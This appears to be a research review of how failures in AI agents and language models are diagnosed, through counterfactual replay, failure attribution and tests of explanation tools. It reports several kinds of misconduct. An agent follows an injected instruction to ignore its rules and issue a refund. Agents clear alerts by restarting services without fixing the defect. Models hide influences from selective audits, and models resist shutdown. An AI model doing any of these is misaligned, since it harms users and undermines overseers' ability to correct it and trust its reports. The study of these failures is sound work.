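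A fixed procedure can miss the cause of a fault. In one case, an inventory service stopped accepting connections. It logged no errors because no calls were reaching it, while the shopping-cart service that depended on it logged hundreds. One agent followed a procedure that didn't include reading the logs, and it identified the cart service as the cause. Another traced the failing calls from service to service and reached the same conclusion, because it had no way to detect a service that had stopped receiving calls. Codex compared every component before and during the fault, found the refused connections and identified the inventory service as the cause.

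Codex's best run, with GPT-6.1 Sol, named a faulty component first in 88.9% of cases. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 11% on OpenRCA, because Bi and colleagues screened out cases with no visible evidence of the fault and didn't ask for the fault's time or reason. The old OpenRCA scores are still clearly out of date, and LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page now lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

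### Repairing a system without explaining it

An agent can name the right component without knowing how the fault spread. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 runs and found that correct answers often came with an incomplete account of how one service had affected the next. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes investigations in which the agent named the right component and the right cause but scored zero on evidence collection.

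Agents can also repair a live system after a wrong diagnosis. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents first submit a diagnosis of a failing cloud system and then try to fix it, without being told whether the diagnosis was right. Depending on the agent, repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% after an incorrect one. Some agents recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy. Others kept trying until something worked, and may have corrected their diagnosis along the way.

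Clark and colleagues take the gap between those figures as a sign that a correct diagnosis helps with the repair. It probably does, but difficulty confounds the comparison, as it does for the search tool's failure rates. Some faults are easier both to diagnose and to repair, so some gap would appear even if agents ignored their diagnoses. One could measure the effect of a correct diagnosis by giving it to agents in randomly chosen runs.

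A repair may also remove only the symptom. According to Clark and colleagues, an agent could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in an earlier test, ITBench, by repeatedly restarting parts of the system, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place. Some failures in SREGym occur only when a system is under strain and an application keeps retrying its requests, and no agent identified both causes.

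To test an explanation, a reviewer can ask for an experiment that would come out differently if the explanation were wrong. Suppose removing an agent's search tool reduces failures, and the auditor says this is because long search results make the agent lose track of its task. Keeping the tool but cutting its results to a few lines should then help about as much. If it doesn't, removing the tool may still be a good fix, but the auditor's explanation is probably wrong.

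## Finding the step that made an agent fail

Experiments on a whole system show which changes lower its failure rate, but a developer looking at one failed run wants to know what went wrong in that run. Researchers call this task "failure attribution". The auditor gets the transcript and names the step that caused the failure, along with the responsible agent if several worked together.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the step that caused a failure as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. This definition is on Pearl's counterfactual level because it concerns how the same run would have gone if the agent had acted differently at that step.

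*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it, and sends a confirmation. Someone reading the transcript might blame the step that issued the refund, but that step only carried out a decision the agent had already made.

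The usual method is still to read the log. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a published tool that defines the decisive step counterfactually, but has a model estimate which step it was from the log, without rerunning the agent. The model may well guess right, but the log doesn't record what the agent would have done after a different decision, so a step that looks bad may have made no difference. The paper mentions an earlier study in which one supposed type of failure, poor checking of results, was also common in successful runs.

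### How well models read transcripts

Zhang and colleagues collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When, and human annotators marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The researchers tried showing a model the whole transcript at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the mistake. With the best method, the model named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

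Later models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on Who&When, which has short runs (9 steps on average) and long ones (29 steps).

| Model | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right step | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
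| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

Even the best-scoring methods miss the step that caused the failure in about half of short runs and six in ten long ones. The ranking is uncertain because the percentages for long runs are consistent with a sample of only 28 transcripts, which would make the gap between 39% and 25% a difference of four transcripts.

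Zheng and colleagues think that models' internal activations contain information about failures that their answers leave out. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open-weight models, using the annotators' labels. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48% of short runs, while the model named it in 11% to 14%, depending on the prompt. However, the classifier may have learned what a labelled mistake typically looks like, which is easier than working out what caused a failure.

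*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, July 2026) replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there and lets the agent continue. If the run then fails, that step is labelled as the cause. The test contains 12,326 failed runs made this way, from 26 benchmarks with text, images and video. These labels have better causal support than a reader's opinion, although an agent that continues from the same point without the error might sometimes fail too.

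In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined how a method can score well on this test. On 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game, GPT-4.1 found the injected step 58.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 57.2% and o3 56.3%. A basic word-counting classifier found the step every time, even though it read each step separately and so couldn't compare the agent's claims with earlier events. On another agent's runs, the classifier found the injected step 95.2% of the time.

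In the text-game runs, an even simpler cue reveals the injected error. The agent writes out its reasoning up to and including the step with the error, but not afterward, so choosing the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored 99.7% or more. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Without such training, GPT-4.1's score fell by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.

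The scores of 56% to 59% therefore don't seem to come from this giveaway, but a near-perfect score from a specially trained model is a reason for a buyer to be suspicious. Failures that agents produce by themselves are a better test. On 55 such failures in a collection called AFTraj, GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time and a word-counting classifier was right 20.0% of the time. On AFTraj's injected errors, the classifier did better than GPT-4.1.

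Models identify the kind of fault more easily than its location. In *VERSE* (2026), a supervising model diagnosed 1,354 runs that had failed after a known fault was injected. Its suggestions included the right kind of fault 98.7% of the time, but it named the exact step in only 36.9% of runs and came within one step in 57.3%.

### When several steps could be to blame

All these scores assume that only one step can correctly be blamed for each failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) objects that many failures have several reasonable explanations. If an agent answers a question by writing code and gets it wrong, one analyst may blame the decision not to search the web, while another accepts that decision and blames a later bug. Three experts marked 289 runs for the paper and disagreed about the faulty steps in up to about 60% of cases.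 The paper concludes that models had scored badly because the tests accepted only one answer. A model sampled several times gave answers that covered many of the experts' different views.

The objection is right about the tests, but disagreement between readers doesn't show that every step they name is a cause. In the example, someone can make the agent search the web in one run, fix the bug in another, and see whether the agent succeeds each time. If both changes work, both analysts have found a repair, and the report should list both.

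The definition has a harder problem when either of two mistakes would have made the run fail on its own. Correcting only one would not prevent the failure, just as fixing only the search tool or only the file reader could still leave an agent flooded with text. No single step therefore meets the definition.

### Rerunning the agent from a chosen step

Shah's method answers the question by experiment:

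1. Restore the run to the moment before a chosen step, leaving all earlier steps as they happened.
2. Change that step. The auditor can let the agent choose again (resampling) or replace its action. It can also replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model.
3. Let the agent continue to the end. Do this many times, because the outcome can vary.
4. Compare the rate of bad outcomes with what happened in the original run, and give a confidence interval.

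Suppose that the support agent, given the same message, decides to refund 40% of the time and always carries out its decision. The auditor resamples each step of the failed run 100 times, with these results:

| Resampled step | Wrong refunds in 100 continuations |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40 |
| Decide on the refund | 40 |
| Issue the refund | 100 |
| Write the confirmation | 100 |

Looking up the order seems as important as the decision only because the agent makes the decision again after every new lookup. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment. Here that step is the decision. Resampling it gives a refund rate with a 95% interval of about 31% to 50%, whereas resampling any later step gives at least 96%.

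Shah's rule can give a different result from the original definition by Zhang and colleagues. If an agent misreads a file at step 3 and has a good chance of noticing the mistake at step 8, the failure is at step 3 under the original definition, but may be at step 8, the last missed opportunity to recover, under Shah's rule. A developer might want to fix either step, so the auditor should report which rule it used.

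Resampling also misses mistakes that the agent makes nearly every time. If the agent issues the refund in 98% of attempts, resampling the decision rarely changes the outcome, so no step looks responsible. The auditor would have to replace the decision with a refusal, or delete the malicious instruction from the message. If the refund rate then falls to 2%, the change would very probably have prevented the refund in this run. Replacement fits the definition because it tests whether a different action would have prevented the failure, while resampling tests only whether the agent was unlucky at that step.

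For failures with joint causes, Shah uses Shapley values, an averaging method also used to divide a prediction among input features. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. Resampling both steps gives a failure rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Keeping one mistake and resampling the other step gives 30%, and keeping both gives 100%. Whichever mistake is kept first adds 21 percentage points, and the other adds 70. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each step 45.5 points, for a total of 91. Looking at one step at a time would give each at least 70 points, or at least 140 together, which is more than the total.

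On a simulated problem like this, Shah's program gave the two steps 44 and 45 points and an irrelevant third step about zero. That confirms the arithmetic and the code, but Shah validated the method only on simulated problems with known answers. The method also doesn't cover tools with real side effects, such as sending an email. An auditor can't undo those effects and has to rerun the agent with simulated tools.

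### Searching for a repair

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose three small corrections for each step of a failed run. A step counts as responsible if at least one of its corrections leads to success. Among the corrections that work, the program keeps the one that changes the fewest words, so the developer gets a specific repair as well as a step number. It found repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

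Calling those repairs "counterfactual" overstates how certain most of them are. The program reran the work only for programming tasks, where it could execute the code. For arithmetic, web questions and medical browsing, a model predicted whether the correction would have succeeded. These tasks account for 354 of the 555 repairs, so nearly two-thirds of the results depend on a model's judgement.

When an agent's behaviour varies, a single success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked. If an agent recovers by itself in 20% of continuations, trying three useless corrections once each has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of producing at least one success. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) addresses this with a control group, called a paired placebo. The agent continues five times after the proposed correction and five times after its original action is replayed at the same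 point. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

In one run, an agent handled a claim for a late delivery but sent the customer an email that left out required information. Seven of the 13 models that diagnosed the failure replaced the email at step 43 with a better one. All five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five after the original email, a gain of 80 percentage points. Two other models went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order, which raised the success rate by 60 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount at step 42, and no continuation succeeded, compared with three of five for the placebo.

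Two quite different repairs worked here, and both count under the scoring, so a repair can count as successful without fixing the earliest cause. Five continuations also give only a rough estimate of the success rate for one run, since three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest average gain, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the differences between models was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Canale and Soulis chose failures that the agents repeated on most attempts, so this test covers mistakes that resampling tends to miss.

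Reruns take a lot of compute, so *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to train a small model that names the decisive step without a rerun. The training data came from correcting steps in failed runs and injecting faults into successful ones, which produced more than 2,000 runs with a known decisive step. On Who&When, the model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%, according to the paper's summary. But at audit time such a model only reads the transcript, and Xu and Gao's results show how easily a trained model can learn accidental signs of an injected fault. Anyone using one should check a sample of its answers with reruns.

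### Comparing labels with reruns

If transcript readers usually found the causes of failures, an agent's chance of success should drop at the steps they name. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured that chance on programming tasks by restarting an agent from many points in its own failed runs and counting how often it went on to succeed. For one agent, this covered 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 continuations per run.

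They then asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most. When a model named a step, the chance of success didn't fall there in 66% of cases. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator flagged only one of those successes, but the chance of success didn't fall at 5 of the 10 human-labeled steps that were tested.

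These results are less damning than they look, for two reasons. Shen and colleagues usually ran 16 continuations from each side of a labelled step, so a measured drop can be off by as much as 35 points, and some real drops will have gone unnoticed. The measure also compares the agent with its own usual behaviour. If the agent nearly always misreads a certain file, its chance of success is equally low before and after it opens the file. A reader who names that step may have found a mistake worth correcting, even though the chance of success doesn't drop there.

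Shen and colleagues also calculated the effect of abandoning a failing run at a chosen point and starting afresh with the remaining steps. Choosing the point from the measured chances raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while choosing it from a model's label lowered expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points.

The measurements also support part of the objection about multiple causes. About two-thirds of the labels were on runs in which no single step accounted for half of the loss. An auditor that has to name one step in such a run will give a misleadingly simple answer.

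### Counting causes across many runs

Auditors often sort hundreds of failures by type and report the most common one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how this can go wrong, using tests in which malicious instructions reach an agent through material it reads. They asked whether the route mattered. Of 9,199 successful attacks, 84.9% arrived in responses from outside services, and the rest came through local files, stored memories or tool descriptions.

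Attacks that used service responses succeeded about as often as the others, in 57.9% of runs compared with 56.5%. After adjusting for the kind of attack and the kind of harm, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated that the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The people who built the tests used service responses in 225 of the 266 labelled tasks (84.6%), so how often they appear is not evidence that they are the agents' weak point.

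These numbers don't prove that the routes are equally dangerous either. The researchers could find the moment when the agent first saw the attack in 97% of the service runs but only 69% of the others. The second figure was below the 70% minimum they had set before looking at outcomes, so they declared the comparison unusable. An auditor can avoid the first mistake by dividing each failure count by the number of runs in which that failure could have happened.

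### Checking that a restored run matches the original

Rerunning an agent from step 12 only helps if the restored situation matches the one the agent was in at that step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that an exact copy of the saved data can still leave out part of that situation. In their test environment, tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. Software generates such random events from a sequence of numbers determined by a starting value called a seed, and the snapshots didn't record how far along the sequence the program was.

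The researchers restored snapshots at 24 points, using the same seeds as the live runs. At the lower failure rate, the restored runs diverged from the live ones at 9 of the 24 points. At the higher rate, they diverged at 20. Five restored copies always matched each other because they resumed from the same wrong place in the random-number sequence, so an auditor who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was perfect. When the researchers also restored the position in the sequence, every copy matched the live run.

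This experiment shows that identical saved files are weak evidence of a faithful replay. It used a fixed script with no language model, and the script retried failed tools until they worked. The final grade never changed, so the experiment doesn't show that any published attribution is wrong.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes a failure to an agent's history should report a measured replay check, which they call a replay certificate:

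1. Decide in advance how closely restored runs must match the original.
2. Continue the run live, without changing its history.
3. Restore the saved state and continue from there, again without changing the history.
4. Report how often the two agree, and confirm that the comparison would detect a difference if there were one.
5. Only then change the history and measure the effect.

The replay methods examined, including *Causal Agent Replay* and *CausalFlow*, don't appear to report how often replaying a run without changes reproduces it. Some other recent work comes close. Canale and Soulis replayed every recorded action and required each result to match exactly before they intervened. Shen and colleagues compared outputs and files after each step and could rebuild 70 of 94 runs. They dropped the rest, so their findings apply only to runs that can be repeated.

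An auditor can restore a run faithfully and still make the wrong edit. If the agent deleted a file at step 3, removing the mistake from its history doesn't bring the file back, so the agent continues in a situation that could never have arisen. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the auditor has to go back to before step 3 or restore the file as well. This problem doesn't arise when editing a prompt to a chat model that uses no tools.

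The check takes little effort when the auditor controls the computer that runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced 34 of 34 model calls exactly there. When they sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, they reproduced none of the four calls they could compare. Four calls is a small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed, but an auditor can't count on exact replay with a hosted model.

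The alternative is to show that restored and live runs succeed equally often, which takes many more runs. With a success rate near 50%, 100 runs of each kind leave a margin of error of 14 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 770 of each. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed, but not yet run, a study of how errors in an agent's history affect its later success. Its largest part uses 288 starting points, with three continuations for each version of the history, and should detect effects of 8 to 10 points. They expect the part that uses hosted models to detect only effects of about 20 points or more.

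An auditor working with a hosted model can report that removing a search result cut the failure rate from 80% to 50% of continuations, if it ran enough continuations, but it can't say for certain that the original run would have succeeded without that result.

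## Explaining why a language model gave an answer

A chatbot without tools is easier to rerun than an agent, because the auditor has no files or websites to restore. To find out why it gave an odd answer, the auditor can change one feature of the prompt, sample a batch of new answers and count how many are still odd. Knowing which feature to change is harder, and some possible causes aren't features of the prompt.

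### Prediction as the test of an explanation

Usually nobody knows the true cause of a model's answer, so an auditor can't check an explanation against it directly. Researchers instead ask whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes, a standard called *counterfactual simulatability*. For example, "the variable names misled the model" implies that renaming the variables will prevent the mistake, which an experiment can disprove. "The model got confused" doesn't help anyone predict the model's behavior, because it is compatible with any result.

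Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, applied this standard on a large scale with a program called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). Most earlier tests planted a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion about the right answer, and measured whether it changed the model's answer. CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, where nobody knows the cause in advance. It has four steps:

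1. *Sample.* The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. *Screen.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer.
3. *Investigate.* An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and samples 30 new answers, and a separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
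4. *Verify.* A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10 go into the test data.

The question stays the same throughout an investigation, so the agent can't redefine the behaviour to suit its results. Each investigation costs about $2 in fees for the investigating models.

### The randomNum case

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's randomNum function takes two numbers, named "max" and "min". It multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else,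 it appeared in 1 of 30.

That edit shows that the names matter, but not which names or whether anything else does. The agent therefore tried other edits, and this table shows some of them.

| Version of the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original names, max and min | 87% |
| Renamed a and b | 3% |
| Renamed a and min | 17% |
| Renamed max and offset | 7% |
| Renamed upper and lower | 57% |
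| The function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment added to say what each parameter does | 73% |
| A request to look for bugs | 43% |

Gemma rarely makes the mistake unless both names suggest the ends of a range. The surrounding animation code doesn't seem to contribute, because the mistake is just as common without it.

In its written explanation, the agent claims more than these results support. It says the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to be helpful was refuted, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. That request may, however, have made Gemma check the arithmetic more carefully, whatever caused the original mistake. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to omit important causes, so they don't treat them as ground truth. They rely instead on the measured results of the edits, which don't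 depend on the agent's interpretation.

### From experiments to true and false claims

Each investigation supplies up to two true claims and two false ones for a prediction test. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues discard claims with measured changes in between, so that the label seldom depends on chance variation.

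In the randomNum case, renaming the parameters to a and b changed the rate by 83 points, which is large enough for a true claim. Adding the comment changed it by 14 points, which is small enough for a false claim. Asking for bugs changed it by 44 points, which is between the two cutoffs, so it gives neither. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the agent thought each edit was promising enough to try.

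The thresholds exclude some real causes. If a behaviour occurs in 40% of answers, an edit that eliminates it changes the rate by only 40 percentage points, so the test can't base a true claim on that edit. The test therefore mostly covers behaviour that a model shows very often.

An edit can also change several things at once. For example, deleting a paragraph might remove both an instruction and a playful tone. To catch such cases, a model that wasn't shown the results compared each edited prompt with the original, described the difference and flagged edits that changed more than one thing. This filter removed about 10% of the claims. Another removed claims with a vague mechanism, and a third removed claims whose result didn't recur when a second agent recreated the edit from a description of it.

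For Gemma, filtering the claims and balancing the numbers of true and false ones reduced the total from 4,433 to 1,294. The remaining claims are skewed towards behaviour with a simple, concrete cause, which should make prediction easier than in a typical audit. The main findings were the same without the filters.

### Tools that read a model's activations

A predictor model then received a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true without being able to run the edit. Claude Opus 4.8 reached an AUROC of 0.814, meaning it rated a true claim above a false one about four times in five. It misjudged roughly a quarter of the claims, so reading a transcript is a reasonable way to choose which edits to try but a poor substitute for trying them.

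Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read the target model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, would improve the predictions. They used three:

- An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of the activation at a chosen point in the text.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

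The predictor could call one of these tools up to five times before answering. It could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. The table gives the AUROC for each predictor on the claims about Gemma.

| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
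| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions much worse. The tools also didn't help when the target model was Qwen3-8B. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

This is probably because the tools describe what is present in the model but rarely what causes what. The causal link was explicit in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 3 of 479 sampled true claims (0.6%). The output usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but the predictor already had both from the transcript. It still had to infer a cause from two things that appeared together, as an auditor does with a log.

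These descriptions can mislead a predictor. One user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a live-video site, but didn't name a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool, and changing that default stopped Gemma from choosing it. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. After reading them, the predictor lowered its estimate of the probability that the default mattered from 0.56 to 0.32.

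In other cases the descriptions pointed to the correct answer, but overall they made Opus 4.8 more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

### Whether the result carries over to system cards

Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, uses tools like these in its system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Karvonen and colleagues give reasons why their result may not apply there. Most of the behaviour in their test is simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A system card might examine more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may leave a clearer trace in the activations. System cards also tend to discuss cases where a tool's output was unusually specific, and those outputs may be more informative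 than average.

Another difference is that system cards often describe what a model believed. An example is the claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". A tool might detect such a state even if it can't identify the cause of an action. (The same kinds of tools have also helped auditors find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.)

Even so, the researchers consider causal claims based on these tools only suggestive. The claim about the permissions bypass is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it thought the bypass illegitimate. That is a counterfactual, and the tools did not help predict counterfactuals in the one setting where somebody could check the predictions. System cards also seldom report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

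Some researchers defend the tools as a source of new hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the tool's suggested cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases aren't many, and a description written by someone who knows the answer can hint at it. But if a strong model can usually find the right cause within a few guesses, the auditor's main difficulty is deciding between them, which takes experiments.

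### Asking about the cause in the right way

The wording of the question can greatly change the answer. Karvonen and colleagues used posts in which people described a personal dispute and asked whether they were in the wrong. In each case, a user added an opinion and the target model agreed with it. The opinion had changed the model's verdict in half of the 300 cases for each target, and in the rest the model would have given the same verdict without it.

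When asked why a target model had reached its verdict, Opus 4.8 blamed the user's opinion every time, which was wrong in the half of cases where the opinion had made no difference. When asked whether removing the opinion would change the verdict, it wrongly blamed the opinion in 12% of the unaffected cases for one target and 3% for the other. However, it missed a third of the cases where the opinion did affect the first target and two-thirds of those for the second. An auditor couldn't rely on either answer without removing the opinion and rerunning the target, but an open "why" question seems to elicit the most visible explanation.

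### Models that explain themselves

The target model might seem better placed than an outside auditor to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether training could bring out this advantage by showing two models their own transcripts and training them to answer yes-or-no questions about claims from CHIVE. Qwen3-8B answered about 37,000 questions and Qwen3.5-397B about 40,000. The larger model had produced the questions by investigating its own behaviour, so its improvement can't have come from a stronger investigator.

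The training carried over to planted hints, which the training questions didn't cover. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always reported that removing a hint would change its answer, whether or not that was true. After training, it correctly reported 82% of the real influences in the personal disputes and wrongly reported an influence in 9% of the unaffected cases. On multiple-choice questions, those rates were 83% and 53%. The larger model almost never reported an influence in the disputes before training. Afterwards, it correctly reported only 11% of the real ones, although it made hardly any false reports.

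On new CHIVE investigations, both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUROC. They had learned to predict their own behavior about as well as a strong outside model reading the same transcript.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but made the strongest predictors worse, because they often named a specific edit confidently but incorrectly. Untrained models' explanations made no difference.

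A model could predict its own behaviour well without any special knowledge of itself. *Privileged access* is information about a model's internal state that the model can use and an outside observer can't. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions about Qwen, and then did the same with questions about Llama. A model with privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than the other model does, but neither Qwen nor Llama had this advantage.

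Karvonen and colleagues report that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Belinda Li and colleagues, 2026) did find privileged access with the same two models when the question was whether a planted hint had changed an answer. One possible explanation is that a model first has to learn its general habits, which takes little data when every question is about a hint and much more when the questions cover thousands of behaviours. Privileged access might then appear for the broader questions only with more training. The effect may also be fragile, since a 2024 test with a different pair of models found no privileged access for questions about hints.

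In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Harry Mayne and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual explanations models generate for their own decisions are unreliable. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), they found that self-explanations do help people or programs predict what a model will do. The second paper is about models that classify structured tables of data, while CHIVE covers mistakes and odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. Their results may not conflict, because a table has far fewer possible causes to consider than a long conversation.

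Self-explanations can also be useful without privileged access. If a model explains a loan decision by citing the applicant's income, that may help a reader even if another model would have given the same explanation. An auditor would therefore treat the target's explanation like any other hypothesis and test it by editing the input.

### Checking the causes a model leaves out

An auditor with a limited budget will probably test the causes that the target model reports as important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that this approach can reward a model for leaving causes out.

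In one set-up, a model answers a question and scores each part of the input for how much it influenced the answer. The auditor then replaces one part at a time and measures how often the answer changes. In one example, a model chooses between two job candidates. Changing a candidate's race and gender doesn't affect the choice, but removing the requirement for punctuality reverses it, so the requirement should score 1 and race and gender should score 0.

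The model loses points according to the squared difference between its score and the measured influence. If the true influence is Δ and the auditor makes n replacements, the expected penalty for a part that the auditor checks is:

penalty = (p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The second term comes from measurement noise and penalizes even an honest model. Suppose replacing a part changes the answer half the time, and the auditor makes three replacements. If the auditor checks that part, reporting 0.5 brings an average penalty of 0.25/3 = 0.083, while reporting 0 brings 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333. But an auditor who checks parts in proportion to their reported importance never checks a part reported as 0, so the model gets no penalty for it. If every part has the same chance of being checked, whatever the model reports, the honest report has the lower average penalty.

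Zhang and colleagues explained the scoring to five commercial models. Almost every time, the models switched between hiding influences and reporting them honestly, depending on how the auditor would choose what to check. This doesn't show that models hide influences in ordinary audits, where nobody offers them points. Still, an auditor can guard against it with little effort by reserving some checks for randomly chosen features, including some that the model said were unimportant.

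If two sentences are each enough to produce the answer, random checks of single features would still miss both, as with the two tools that could each flood an agent with text.

### Motives and ambiguous instructions

An auditor can rename a parameter to test whether its name affected an answer, but can't test a suspected motive by deleting it from the prompt. In 2025, researchers disputed why some models appeared to resist being shut down in the middle of a task. One explanation was self-preservation. Another was that the instructions were ambiguous, so a model could reasonably treat finishing the task as its priority.

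*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, a research digest, reports that some models prevented a shutdown 89% of the time. It describes the models as resisting shutdown "to complete tasks", which is a causal explanation. The 89% rate doesn't support that explanation over other explanations that could also produce a high rate.

An auditor can test whether the resistance depends on ambiguity in the prompt by adding that a shutdown takes priority over the task and running the model again. If the resistance disappears, the ambiguity was necessary for it. But this result wouldn't rule out a weak tendency towards self-preservation, which might also give way to a clear order. If the resistance continues, ambiguity can't be the whole cause, but the model may still be resisting to finish its task rather than to preserve itself.

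Further edits could separate those last two explanations. The auditor could schedule the shutdown for after the task is complete, when resisting it would no longer help the model finish. Or the shutdown could apply to another program that the task depends on, which would interrupt the task but leave the model running. Each edit changes a circumstance, and the auditor still has to infer the motive, so a conclusion about self-preservation needs several consistent results.

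### When a model suspects a test

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is even harder to isolate. Suppose an agent avoids a tool that carries a warning, but uses it after the auditor deletes the warning. The warning may have deterred the agent directly. It may also have made the situation look like a safety test, and the agent may be more careful in tests. The edit changed only one sentence of the prompt, so a filter that rejects edits that change several things would probably accept it.

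The scenario confounds comparisons between runs where the model mentions a test and runs where it doesn't, because an extreme scenario gives the model more reason both to suspect a test and to refuse.

Runs without suspicion may also be rare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines leading models before release. In one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. That leaves about 4% of runs for comparison. We can't tell from this figure how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether the thought changed what it did.

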